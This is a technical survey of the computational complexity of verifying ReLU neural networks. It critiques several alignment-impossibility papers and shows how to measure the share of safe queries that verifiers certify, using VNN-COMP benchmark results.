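The network gives each clause a value of 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is, and its output is the sum of these values. For a formula with m clauses, the property "the output stays below m" fails exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast exact verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Real inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, which is a problem because setting every input to ½ makes any formula look satisfiable. The three terms of each clause then add up to 1.5, so every clause evaluates to 1. To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for each variable and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. But every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement, including ½, where the result is 0. Requiring the result to equal ε works, because within this range only 0 and 1 give that value. Sälzer and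 Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the encoding and a second gap in the proof, and the theorem still holds.

The second gap was that the violating input might take too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on as the short proof that a network is unsafe. Given the list, a linear program finds a violating input that matches it, if there is one, as in neuron splitting. Checking every list, at most 2ᵏ for k ReLUs, therefore gives every safe ReLU network a finite proof by cases, but 300 ReLUs can require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. If every safe network had a short proof of safety, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems where every "no" has a short proof. Most researchers also doubt that NP equals coNP.

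Simple networks can be just as hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange prove NP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this to any output limit and any input region that contains an open set. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), it is coNP-complete to decide whether a deep network with four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1 always outputs at least ½.

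Shallow networks with few inputs are easier to verify, because one can enumerate all the regions on which the network is linear. For ℓ−1 hidden layers of width n and d inputs, this takes time of order n^((ℓ−1)d), apart from a polynomial factor. With 50 neurons per layer, this expression equals 2,500 for one hidden layer and two inputs, and about 10⁵¹ for six hidden layers and five inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that no method can do essentially better in the worst case if 3-SAT requires exponential time.

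### Certifying a smaller radius

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves a limit, assuming P ≠ NP, on how closely polynomial-time algorithms can approximate the true radius, which is the distance to the nearest violation. No such algorithm can keep the ratio of the true radius to the certified radius below 0.99 ln n on all networks with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, this bound is about 9. Distance here is the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs.

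The proof starts from the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element. The simplest version has one input per set, one neuron per element, and inputs of 0 or 1. All inputs start at 0, and changing one to 1 selects its set. The neuron for an element computes 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the number of selected sets that contain it, so it outputs 1 once the element is covered. The network's output becomes positive only when every element is covered. For the elements 1, 2, 3 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3}, the smallest cover has two sets, so the nearest violation is at distance 2. A good estimate of the radius would therefore also be a good estimate of the size of the smallest cover, and earlier work had shown that finding such an estimate is NP-hard.

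For real-valued inputs, Weng and colleagues add neurons so that a set counts as selected only when its input is close to 1. They also count the maximum of several values as one neuron. A network built only from ReLUs needs more neurons to compute a maximum, so the ratio proved unavoidable for it is a smaller multiple of the logarithm of the network's size.

Bounding the output is harder still. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

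Measured ratios can be much better than these theorems suggest. Weng and colleagues introduced Fast-Lin in the same paper, and its certified radii on small networks were within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact radii from Reluplex. The experiment used trained image classifiers rather than the networks in the theorem, which encode hard covering problems.

### From one missed network to a share

If a sound polynomial-time verifier certified every safe query, any query it failed to certify would be unsafe. The verifier would then solve an NP-complete problem, so P would equal NP. If P ≠ NP, every sound polynomial-time verifier therefore misses infinitely many safe queries, because if it missed only finitely many, a programmer could add them to the code as exceptions and it would certify every safe query.

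Like the barrier theorems for relaxations, this argument doesn't establish what share of safe networks a verifier certifies. The verifier could miss a billionth of the safe networks in a population, or all of them, and it could certify every safe network on a finite list.

Katz and colleagues' own experiments show that the theorem determines little in practice. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex proved 130 queries, found 36 violations and timed out on 5, so its query coverage was at least 130 ÷ 135, or 96%. Each network has 300 ReLUs, but the 41 proofs of the first property took an average of only about 37,000 splits each.

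*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that exact verification can stay hard after small random changes to a network's weights, so the hardness does not generally depend on weights that line up exactly. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network with four ReLUs per clause. Each satisfied clause adds exactly 1/3 to the output, and each unsatisfied clause adds nothing. Inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the best assignment of true and false to the variables.

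The network's maximum output is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable, and at most 0.3m if every choice breaks at least a tenth of the m clauses. Telling these two kinds of formula apart is NP-hard. Soltanalian sets the safety limit halfway between the two maximums, at 19m/60, and adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias. For at least 64 clauses, the noise makes a safe network unsafe, or the reverse, with probability below 0.04%. A sound and complete verifier that was fast on average over the noise, whatever the starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which researchers consider very unlikely.

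The same construction has a consequence for coverage that Soltanalian does not draw. A fast, sound verifier that certified at least 1% of the safe noisy copies of every safe starting network could be used to solve the NP-hard problem. To test a large formula, one would run the verifier on 1,000 noisy copies of the formula's network. If the formula is satisfiable, all the copies are almost certainly unsafe, and the verifier certifies none. If every choice breaks a tenth of the clauses, nearly all the copies are safe, and the verifier certifies about ten or more.

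So unless NP has fast randomised algorithms, every fast, sound verifier has a network coverage below 1% on some population of this kind. The same argument works for any other percentage above zero, so no fast, sound verifier has a guaranteed coverage above zero that holds for every population. The starting networks encode hard formulas, and Soltanalian makes no claim about typical trained networks.

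### The trilemma and its coverage gap

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies impossibility results to alignment, the goal that an AI system behave as people intend. It presents a trilemma in which no procedure can be sound, complete over the full input domain, and tractable (able to finish in polynomial time), but any two are possible. Reluplex is sound and complete, bound propagation is sound and tractable, and a program that always answers "aligned" is complete and tractable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites both Agarwal and Katz et al. as evidence against general alignment guarantees, but notes that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

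For ReLU networks, the trilemma follows from NP-completeness if P ≠ NP. Agarwal adds a second argument, intended to hold even if P = NP, that a fast verifier can query only finitely many inputs and so cannot rule out misbehaviour on the others. The paper's example is a family of threshold classifiers on the range from 0 to 1. Classifier θ outputs 1 if x > θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most a boundary τ, such as 0.05.

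Suppose a verifier queries n fixed points. These points divide the range into n + 1 intervals, at least one of which has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. Agarwal places τ in the middle of that interval. All classifiers with θ inside the interval give the same outputs at every query, and some of them are misaligned, so a sound verifier can certify none of them. It therefore fails to certify the aligned classifiers in the interval, which occupy half of it, a width of at least 1/(2(n + 1)), or 0.05 for nine queries.

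This gap is a share of all classifiers, whereas coverage is a share of the safe ones. Let θ be uniform on the range and the queries be 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9. With τ = 0.05, the verifier misses every aligned classifier with θ above 0, so its coverage is zero. With τ = 0.55, it again misses an interval of width 0.05, but it certifies every classifier with θ below 0.5, so its coverage is 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or 91%.

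#### Testing the proof

The proof assumes that a verifier must give the same verdict to two systems whose outputs match at the queried points. Yet Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and a program that reads θ and compares it with τ is sound, complete and extremely fast. Bound propagation also reads the parameters, and it computes bounds that hold for every input in the box without querying inputs one at a time. Agarwal's experiment uses interval bounds, so the gap it measures comes from a loose relaxation rather than from a limited number of queries.

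If P = NP, the second argument would not hold for ReLU networks with linear properties. Verifying them would take polynomial time, because finding a violation is a problem in NP. Sälzer and Lange's proof that the problem is in NP does not require a bounded input region, so an infinite domain does not by itself rule out polynomial-time verification.

The number 1/(2(n + 1)) also depends on Agarwal placing the boundary after the verifier has fixed its queries. If the verifier knows that τ is 0.05, it can query x = 0.05. An output of 1 means that θ is below 0.05, so the classifier is aligned. An output of 0 means that θ is at least 0.05, so the classifier is aligned only if θ = 0.05. One query therefore certifies every aligned classifier except θ = 0.05, and for uniform θ the coverage is 100%.

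Even a verifier that learns τ only at the end can do better than the bound by choosing each query based on the previous answers. Halving the range nine times locates θ to within 1/512, so the verifier misses a width of at most 0.002 wherever the boundary lies, below the bound's supposed minimum of 0.05. The bound is correct for someone who records outputs at fixed points and learns the safety limit afterwards, for instance when checking an old test log against a new requirement.

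### What survives for black-box testing

The core of Agarwal's argument does apply to a tester who sees only outputs, provided that the possible networks are varied enough. Three ReLUs are enough to build a spike:

(h/w) × (max(0, x − c + w) − 2·max(0, x − c) + max(0, x − c − w))

A spike function has height h at x = c and is zero everywhere further than w from c. Adding such a spike between two test points can make a safe network unsafe without changing any test result. A sound tester who cannot rule out such spikes therefore cannot certify any network, however many tests they run, so coverage is exactly zero. This result is stronger than the bound for threshold classifiers, which have only one parameter and so cannot contain spikes.

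To do better, the tester needs other knowledge about the network. Suppose the network has one input, between 0 and 1, and its output changes by at most L per unit of change in that input. The tester can space n tests evenly so that every input is within 1/(2n) of a test. The property then holds everywhere if all the tested outputs are at least L/(2n) below the limit. For L = 10 and n = 100, a margin of 0.05 is enough. The same spacing in d dimensions takes 100ᵈ tests, which is far too many for an image. The tester also usually has to compute a trustworthy value of L from the network's weights.

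Random tests support a weaker statement. If 3,000 independently drawn inputs all pass, one can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of inputs from that distribution fail. The result doesn't show which inputs fail, if any do, and a single failing input makes the query unsafe.

### Complexity of the instance

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that safety verification has a limit that no amount of computing power can overcome. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a string of a million random bits almost always needs a program about as long as itself. Hasan lets x encode an input, a system's output and a policy, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy.

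The theorem applies to any sound formal system whose proofs a program can list. For all sufficiently large n, the system cannot prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x. If it could, a program could search through the proofs until it found such a statement, and then print its x. That program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log n bits to store n, so it would be a description of x shorter than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n.

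Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above some level of complexity does not follow. The obstacle is the statement K(x) > n, which is unprovable for large n even on its own, and a verifier never needs to prove it. Suppose the policy is that the output must not exceed 9, and x records an input of a million random bits with an output of 3. Comparing 3 with 9 proves P(x), although K(x) is about a million. Whenever a program can check compliance, a record of its run on a compliant instance is a proof of P(x), so every compliant instance has a proof.

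As a remedy, Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each instance and having a fixed procedure check it. If this works for every compliant instance, the impossibility conclusion is false. Networks with complicated weights can also be easy to certify. For example, a network with a million random weights and a last layer of zeros has high Kolmogorov complexity, but its output is constant and interval bounds are exact.

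### Why undecidability stops short of fixed networks

Rice's theorem concerns programs in general. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, derive this from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. For example, given any program M and input i, one can build a second program that runs M on i, discards the result, and then gives a permitted answer. The second program always gives a permitted answer if M stops on i, and never answers if M does not. An algorithm that decided whether programs always give permitted answers would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

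In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies Rice's theorem to systems that can run arbitrary programs on unbounded inputs, then considers whether finite hardware avoids the resulting undecidability. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can list all first-order statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all finite hardware configurations, but concedes that exhaustive search decides the question for any fixed finite structure.

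A verification query concerns one network and one input region. A feed-forward network performs a fixed number of operations and stops, so it cannot encode the halting problem. Melo and colleagues note that 2ᴸ runs are enough to check every input of L bits. For real-valued inputs, the proof by cases needs at most 2ᵏ linear programs. This procedure works for ReLU networks of every size, so the question is decidable even though there are infinitely many such networks. Agarwal likewise accepts that Rice's theorem does not cover deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite precision.

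Loops can make verification undecidable again. Melo and colleagues give the example of a language model inside an agent that may call it endlessly. Limiting the number of steps restores decidability, but T steps of a network with k ReLUs can produce 2^(kT) cases. Some endless loops still have short proofs, such as those based on the two one-step conditions in the cersyve benchmark. Undecidability means that no method can settle all looping systems, but it doesn't determine how many a given method can settle.

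### Guarantees over random circuits

Some researchers have stated guarantees over a fraction of random objects, which looks closer to coverage. The Alignment Research Center looks for formal explanations of how neural networks behave. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* concerns reversible circuits, which map each 3n-bit string to a distinct 3n-bit string, and the property that no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros.

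There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each of them would have about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The probability that none of them does is then about e^(−2ⁿ), or roughly 10⁻¹⁴ for n = 5, so a circuit with this property probably has some special structure that explains it. The conjecture is that a polynomial-time checker can read a circuit and a short "advice" string describing such structure, and accept every circuit with the property when given suitable advice, while rejecting 99% of random circuits whatever the advice.

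| | Sound verifier with 99% network coverage | Checker in the conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Has the property | Certifies 99% of a stated population | Accepts all, given the right advice |
| Lacks the property | Never certifies | May accept some |
| Needs advice | No | Yes, and the conjecture provides no way to find it |

The verifier may miss safe networks, whereas the conjectured checker accepts every circuit that has the property but may also accept circuits that lack it. The checker's acceptance therefore does not certify that a circuit has the property. If it accepted 1% of random circuits and the property is as rare as the estimate suggests, nearly all of those accepted would lack the property. The Alignment Research Center notes that replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which short proofs for all safe ReLU networks would also imply.

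A later post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, uses a slightly weaker version that counts only random circuits without the property. It shows that the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself under a plausible extra assumption. False acceptances would be rarer under these stronger versions, but the checker would still not be a sound verifier.

*Low probability estimation*, a talk on related work, describes another conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", which the researchers study on randomly initialised networks. The conjecture is that an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. Such an algorithm would estimate how often a network fails, but it would not prove that the network never fails. Even a correct estimate of one failure in a billion would mean that the query is unsafe,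 because some input causes a failure.

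## Measuring the share of safe queries certified

Users have to measure a verifier's coverage on trained networks by running it on a set of queries. Some of the queries it leaves undecided may be safe, so the result is usually a range.

### Bounds from proofs and attacks

Suppose a sound verifier certifies C of N queries and an attack finds violations in A of them. At least C queries are safe and at most N − A are, so

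C/(N − A) ≤ coverage ≤ 1.

For the invented set of 100 queries, C = 56 and A = 24 give the earlier range of 74% to 100%. A better attack raises the lower bound because each new violation removes a query from the denominator. The upper bound falls only if more queries are proved safe.

Papers on robustness usually give percentages of test images instead of counts. "Adversarial accuracy" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and on which the attack fails. It equals (N − A)/N if A includes the images misclassified even without any change. Certified accuracy divided by adversarial accuracy is therefore the same lower bound on coverage.

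A stronger verifier, usually one that uses branch and bound, can narrow the range from both sides. It only has to run on the open queries. If V queries now have a proof from either verifier and T remain unresolved, the number of safe queries lies between V and V + T, so

C/(V + T) ≤ coverage ≤ C/V.

In the invented set, suppose the stronger verifier proves 10 of the 20 open queries safe, finds violations in 5 and runs out of time on 5. Then V = 66 and T = 5, so the first verifier's coverage is between 79% and 85%. The true figure was 80%. The same formula with C = V gives the stronger verifier's coverage, which is at least 66 ÷ 71, or 93%.

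Both formulas assume that no query is both proved and violated, but rounding can produce such cases. One benchmark in the 2026 competition has 50 queries about adaptive cruise control. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of them and found violations in the other 16, while two other tools each received credit for 17 violations. At least one query was therefore counted as both proved and violated. The rules permit this because a counterexample earns full points even if the network's output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001. Coverage calculations should leave such near misses out of A.

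### Sampling error

The bounds describe only the queries that someone ran. Extending them to other queries from the same source adds a sampling error. If n safe queries are an independent random sample and the verifier certifies a share p of them, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way. For 56 of 70 safe queries, the interval runs from about 71% to 89%. If the verifier certifies all n, the formula gives an error of zero, which is too optimistic. One can then be 95% confident that it misses at most about 3/n of the safe queries.

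The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark suits this calculation because a program generates its queries at random and their answers are known. The program turns 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does, and the unsatisfiable formulas give safe queries. α,β-CROWN proved all 50 safe, so its coverage of safe queries from this generator is at least about 94%. PyRAT, a verifier based on abstract interpretation, proved 39, so its estimated coverage is 78%, with an interval from about 66% to 90%.

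Most benchmarks are not samples of independent queries. Malbeware, a malware classification benchmark, applies 50 specifications to each of three networks. Bosman, Berger and colleagues found in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that an image which tolerates large changes on one network generally does so on others too. If the same holds for malware, Malbeware's 150 queries contain less information than 150 unrelated ones. The 186 ACAS Xu queries are not a sample, so a figure for them has no sampling error, but it gives no statistical basis for a claim about other control systems.

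Reusing test images also biases the results. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that researchers commonly tune their training settings on the test set. When they tuned on separate images instead, the resulting CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 2/255 had worse combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy on the test set. Published certified accuracies are therefore probably higher than they would be on new images. Coverage could shift in either direction because it is a ratio. Results also vary with the random seed used in training, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 percentage points over three seeds.

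### Six networks with 10,000 queries each

The largest recent measurement is the 1,000-second trial of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers. All six are convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, a method that combines interval bounds with attacks. The table's figures rest on the assumption that a query is unsafe if α,β-CROWN neither proved it safe nor timed out.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Certified | Timed out | Coverage at least |
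|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 6,604 | 658 | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 6,028 | 1,433 | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 3,549 | 134 | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 3,460 | 132 | 96.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 2,781 | 236 | 92.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 2,835 | 401 | 87.6% |
| All six | | 25,257 | 2,994 | 89.4% |

Timeouts are 5% of all queries but 10.6% of those that may be safe, so the timeout rate understates how uncertain coverage is. For the wide network at 2/255, timeouts leave a 19-percentage-point range for coverage, while the sampling error of the lower bound is about 0.9 points. More test images would barely reduce the uncertainty, but more computing time or a better attack would.

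Timeouts can also hide which network is more robust. At 2/255, the standard network has a certified accuracy of 66.0% and the wide one 60.3%. If every query that timed out were safe, the standard network would be robust on 72.6% of the images and the wide one on 74.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust but harder to verify.

Certified accuracy is also a poor guide to coverage. The standard TinyImageNet network has the lowest certified accuracy of the six, 27.8%, but α,β-CROWN certifies at least 92.2% of its safe queries. The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 has more than twice the certified accuracy, but the lower bound on its coverage is 11 points smaller.

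### Linear bounds and branch and bound on the same networks

*CTBench* (2025), a benchmark for certified training, lists differing certification methods as one reason published results are hard to compare. The difference between two verifiers' results on the same network measures the weaker one's coverage.

Kaulen and colleagues report results for the CIFAR-10 networks that De Palma and colleagues used to introduce MTL-IBP. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, a fast incomplete verifier certified 51.35% of test images and a complete one certified 63.24%. The fast verifier therefore certified at most 81.2% (51.35 ÷ 63.24) of the safe images. At 8/255, the two verifiers certified 34.64% and 35.44%, so the upper bound is 97.7%.

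The lower bounds come from copies that Kaulen and colleagues trained with published settings. They ran CROWN's linear bounds and an attack on each copy. In the table, "IBP" means training on interval bounds over the whole input region, while SABR uses interval bounds over a smaller box inside it.

| Training | Radius | Certified by linear bounds | Adversarial accuracy | Coverage at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
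| IBP | 2/255 | 53.21% | 57.50% | 92.5% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 46.29% | 64.06% | 72.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 50.09% | 68.76% | 72.8% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 33.63% | 36.93% | 91.1% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 34.47% | 38.77% | 88.9% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 32.33% | 38.06% | 84.9% |

For MTL-IBP at 2/255, linear bounds cover at least 73% of the copy's safe images and at most 81% of the original network's. Because the two figures come from different networks, the range is only a rough estimate for either. If the attack failed on about as many images for the original as for the copy, branch and bound covered at least 92% of the original's safe images. Linear bounds cover a larger share of safe images on the network trained with IBP, at least 92.5%, although fewer of that network's images are safe.

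Even networks trained with the same method can differ in coverage. Kaulen and colleagues ranked networks by their certified accuracy under linear bounds and again under complete verification. If linear bounds certified the same fraction of the provable images on every network, the two rankings would match. The rankings nearly matched for twelve MTL-IBP networks at radius 8/255, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. For ten MTL-IBP networks at radius 2/255, the correlation was only 0.33. Coverage measured on one network at 2/255 is therefore not a reliable estimate for another.

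Complete verification of the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. Certified accuracies were lower with the shorter limit, but mostly the same networks came out best. The shorter limit is therefore good enough for choosing between networks, while the longer one gives tighter bounds on coverage.

#### Benchmarks with every query resolved

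In several benchmarks of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN either proved or disproved every query. If its verdicts are right, the number of safe queries in those benchmarks is known, and the share that each other tool certified can be calculated exactly. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, is useful for comparison. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then linear bounds with optimised slopes, and never splits a query.

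| Benchmark | Task | Safe queries | Proved by SuperSimple | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malbeware | Malware classification | 121 | 120 | 99.2% |
| Distribution shift | Slanted digits | 64 | 53 | 82.8% |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft advisories | 139 | 54 | 38.8% |
| safeNLP | Sentence classification | 418 | 161 | 38.5% |
| ReluSplitter | Rewritten older queries | 96 | 28 | 29.2% |
| LinearizeNN | Aircraft taxiing | 59 | 14 | 23.7% |
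| NN4Sys | Databases and video streaming | 194 | 26 | 13.4% |

The same method certifies nearly every safe query in one benchmark and about one in seven in another. Some of the uncertified safe queries may have timed out, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. ReluSplitter deliberately makes queries harder by rewriting a network from an older benchmark so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons.

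Intervals are harder to assess because no competition entry used them without splitting. Agate, an early prototype, combined intervals with splitting of the input range and proved 85 of the 139 safe ACAS Xu queries (61%) and 162 of the 418 in safeNLP (39%). Intervals with splitting therefore beat one pass of linear bounds on ACAS Xu, where networks have five inputs, and about equalled it on safeNLP, where they have 30. Agate proved no queries safe on the other five benchmarks in the table, but faults in the unfinished software could be the reason.

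### Pooling the results of several tools

Every query proved by a sound verifier is safe, so dividing one tool's proofs by the number of queries that at least one tool has proved gives an upper bound on that tool's coverage. The competition's regular track had 3,373 queries in 2026. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 of them safe and found violations in 1,182, leaving 209 undecided, so between 1,982 and 2,191 queries are safe. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, proved 1,028, so its coverage is between 47% (1,028 ÷ 2,191) and 52% (1,028 ÷ 1,982).

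| Tool | Queries proved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 90–100% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 89–98% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 75–83% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 72–80% |
| NNV | 1,028 | 47–52% |
| Bright | 1,026 | 47–52% |
| CORA | 878 | 40–44% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 25–27% |

The table counts every reported proof and violation as valid, although some tools gave wrong verdicts. NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. If some of NNV's 1,028 results come from that method, its real coverage is lower. The table leaves out SobolBox, whose "unsat" answers are based on sampling and optimisation. Its developer describes them as high-confidence but unsound, so they are not certificates.

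Competition scores and "solved" percentages differ from coverage because they count a counterexample the same as a proof. SuperSimple solved 76% of the safeNLP queries by finding counterexamples for all 662 unsafe queries and proving 38.5% of the safe ones.

### Distortions from the choice of queries

If a tool skips a benchmark, a pooled figure counts every query in it as a miss. Bright, a verifier still under development, entered 11 of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track. On those 11, α,β-CROWN proved 1,287 queries and Bright proved 1,026, so Bright's coverage is at most 80%. NNV proved 886 on the same benchmarks, or at most 69%. Bright and NNV look equal in the pooled table because NNV also proved queries in benchmarks that Bright did not enter. The pooled figure is still the right one for a user whose queries resemble the whole track, since a tool cannot certify anything about a network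 it cannot read.

Large benchmarks also dominate the total. SafeNLP alone accounts for 418 of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 proofs, while the cersyve benchmark on safety certificates accounts for six. Averaging coverage across benchmarks would weight them equally. Neither the total nor the average is right in general, and for a user with a particular application, coverage on the benchmark closest to it is more useful than either.

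The participants influence which queries count. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of them vote for it, and they have a reason to prefer benchmarks that their tools can handle. Many also propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, alone or with partners, and these account for 731 of the tool's 1,982 proofs. In one of the seven, on the stability of a drone controller, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved all 68 safe queries and no other tool proved any.

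The selection of benchmarks changes every year, so comparing proof counts across years doesn't measure progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 regular benchmarks for the 2025 competition. A tool could prove more queries in 2026 because that year had eight more benchmarks.

The strongest distortion comes from choosing queries by difficulty. The benchmark called Challenging Certified Training contains 60 queries from the six networks in the 60,000-query trial. For each network, its proposer picked ten queries according to how long α,β-CROWN had taken in that trial:

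| Time in the trial | Queries picked per network |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | 2 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 |
| Timed out at 1,000 seconds | 3 |

Timeouts make up 30% of this benchmark but 5% of the full trial. For the standard network at 8/255, where only 1.3% of queries timed out, timeouts are 22 times as common in the benchmark. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the 60 queries and found violations in 11. At most 49 queries were therefore safe, so its coverage was at least 27 ÷ 49, or 55%. On the full set it was at least 89%. The competition also allowed only 360 seconds per query on average. SuperSimple proved none of the 60, although linear bounds certify most of the safe images on similar networks.

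If the size of each group in the full set is known, one can correct for such a selection by weighting each query by its group's share of the full set divided by that group's share of the sample. For the standard network at 8/255, a query that timed out would count 1.34 ÷ 30, or about 0.04. With only two or three queries per group, however, the corrected figure would have a very large sampling error. The benchmark is useful for its purpose, comparing strong verifiers on hard cases, but not for estimating how often a verifier succeeds on ordinary images.

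### Coverage at every radius

Robustness benchmarks usually fix one radius. Bosman and colleagues object that the user must know in advance which radius matters, and two networks with equal robust accuracy at that radius can differ greatly in how much further their inputs can be changed before the predicted class changes.

Bosman and colleagues estimate a "critical ε" for each input, the largest radius at which the network provably keeps the correct class. These radii, collected over many inputs, form the network's robustness distribution. A complete verifier can find each one by binary search. If it proves the network robust at a radius of 0.02 and finds a violation at 0.04, the critical ε lies between them, and the search tries 0.03 next. The researchers run queries at several radii in parallel, because any single query may time out. When one query finishes, they cancel the ones it makes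 unnecessary, since a proof also covers all smaller radii and a violation also rules out all larger ones.

The same idea turns coverage into a curve. Suppose an incomplete verifier has a largest certified radius for each input, which can never exceed the critical ε. Then

coverage at ε = (inputs with certified radius ≥ ε) ÷ (inputs with critical ε ≥ ε).

A verifier's coverage depends on the radius tested, even when the verifier is equally tight on every image. For example, suppose five images have critical radii of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and a verifier certifies each image up to exactly half its critical radius. At ε = 0.01, all five images are safe and the verifier certifies four, so coverage is 80%. At 0.02, it certifies two of the four safe images, or 50%. At 0.03, it certifies none of the three safe images, or 0%.

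The search often ends with a gap between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest radius at which a violation was found. Using the violated radii in the denominator gives a lower bound on coverage, and using the proved radii gives an upper bound, just as with a single radius. These gaps limit the method on larger problems. Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification took too much computation to produce dependable distributions for their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images.

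On MNIST their results were clearer. For 11 of 12 widely used networks, a statistical test supported a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the critical radii follow a bell curve. If this holds, two numbers describe the whole distribution: the median m and the standard deviation σ of the logarithms. For a verifier that always certifies a fixed fraction c of the critical radius,

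coverage at ε = Φ(ln(cm/ε)/σ) ÷ Φ(ln(m/ε)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With c = ½ and σ = 0.5, coverage is 92% at a quarter of the median radius and 17% at the median itself. Real verifiers do not certify a constant fraction, so the formula only illustrates how quickly coverage can fall.

The log-normal shape did not hold for most of the networks that Bosman and colleagues trained to resist attacks. For the 12 MNIST networks, the radii did not differ significantly between training and test images, which gives some reason to expect similar radii on new images of the same kind.

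### Tools that complement each other

A user who can run several verifiers needs to know how many safe queries they certify together, which can't be worked out from their separate totals. On safeNLP, NNV proved 254 of the 418 safe queries and CORA proved 258. Together they could have certified anywhere from 62% of the safe queries, if CORA proved every query that NNV did, to all of them, if their proofs overlapped as little as possible. Finding the actual share requires the results for individual queries.

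Suppose there are ten safe queries. Tool A certifies queries 1 to 8, tool B certifies queries 1 to 7, and tool C certifies queries 9 and 10.

| Tool | Coverage | Lost if the tool is removed | Shared credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1 query | 4.5 |
| B | 70% | 0 queries | 3.5 |
| C | 20% | 2 queries | 2 |

The third column gives each tool's marginal contribution, the number of queries that only this tool certifies. C has the lowest coverage but the largest marginal contribution, so someone who already runs A would certify more queries by adding C than by adding B. However, two identical tools both score zero on this measure, no matter how many queries they certify. The last column avoids this by dividing the credit for each query equally among the tools that certify it. The result equals the Shapley value from game theory, which is the number of queries a tool adds, averaged over every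 order of adding the tools.

On the benchmarks that α,β-CROWN resolved completely in 2026, no other tool could add a proof. The largest apparent addition on the other benchmarks came from a tool called ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 queries on vision transformers (a type of image network), while α,β-CROWN proved 123. If ACT's proofs are valid, they add at least 77 safe queries to the pool, and NNV's coverage over the whole track falls to at most 50%. ACT's proofs need checking before they are counted, because the benchmark's designers removed any query for which they found a violation, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

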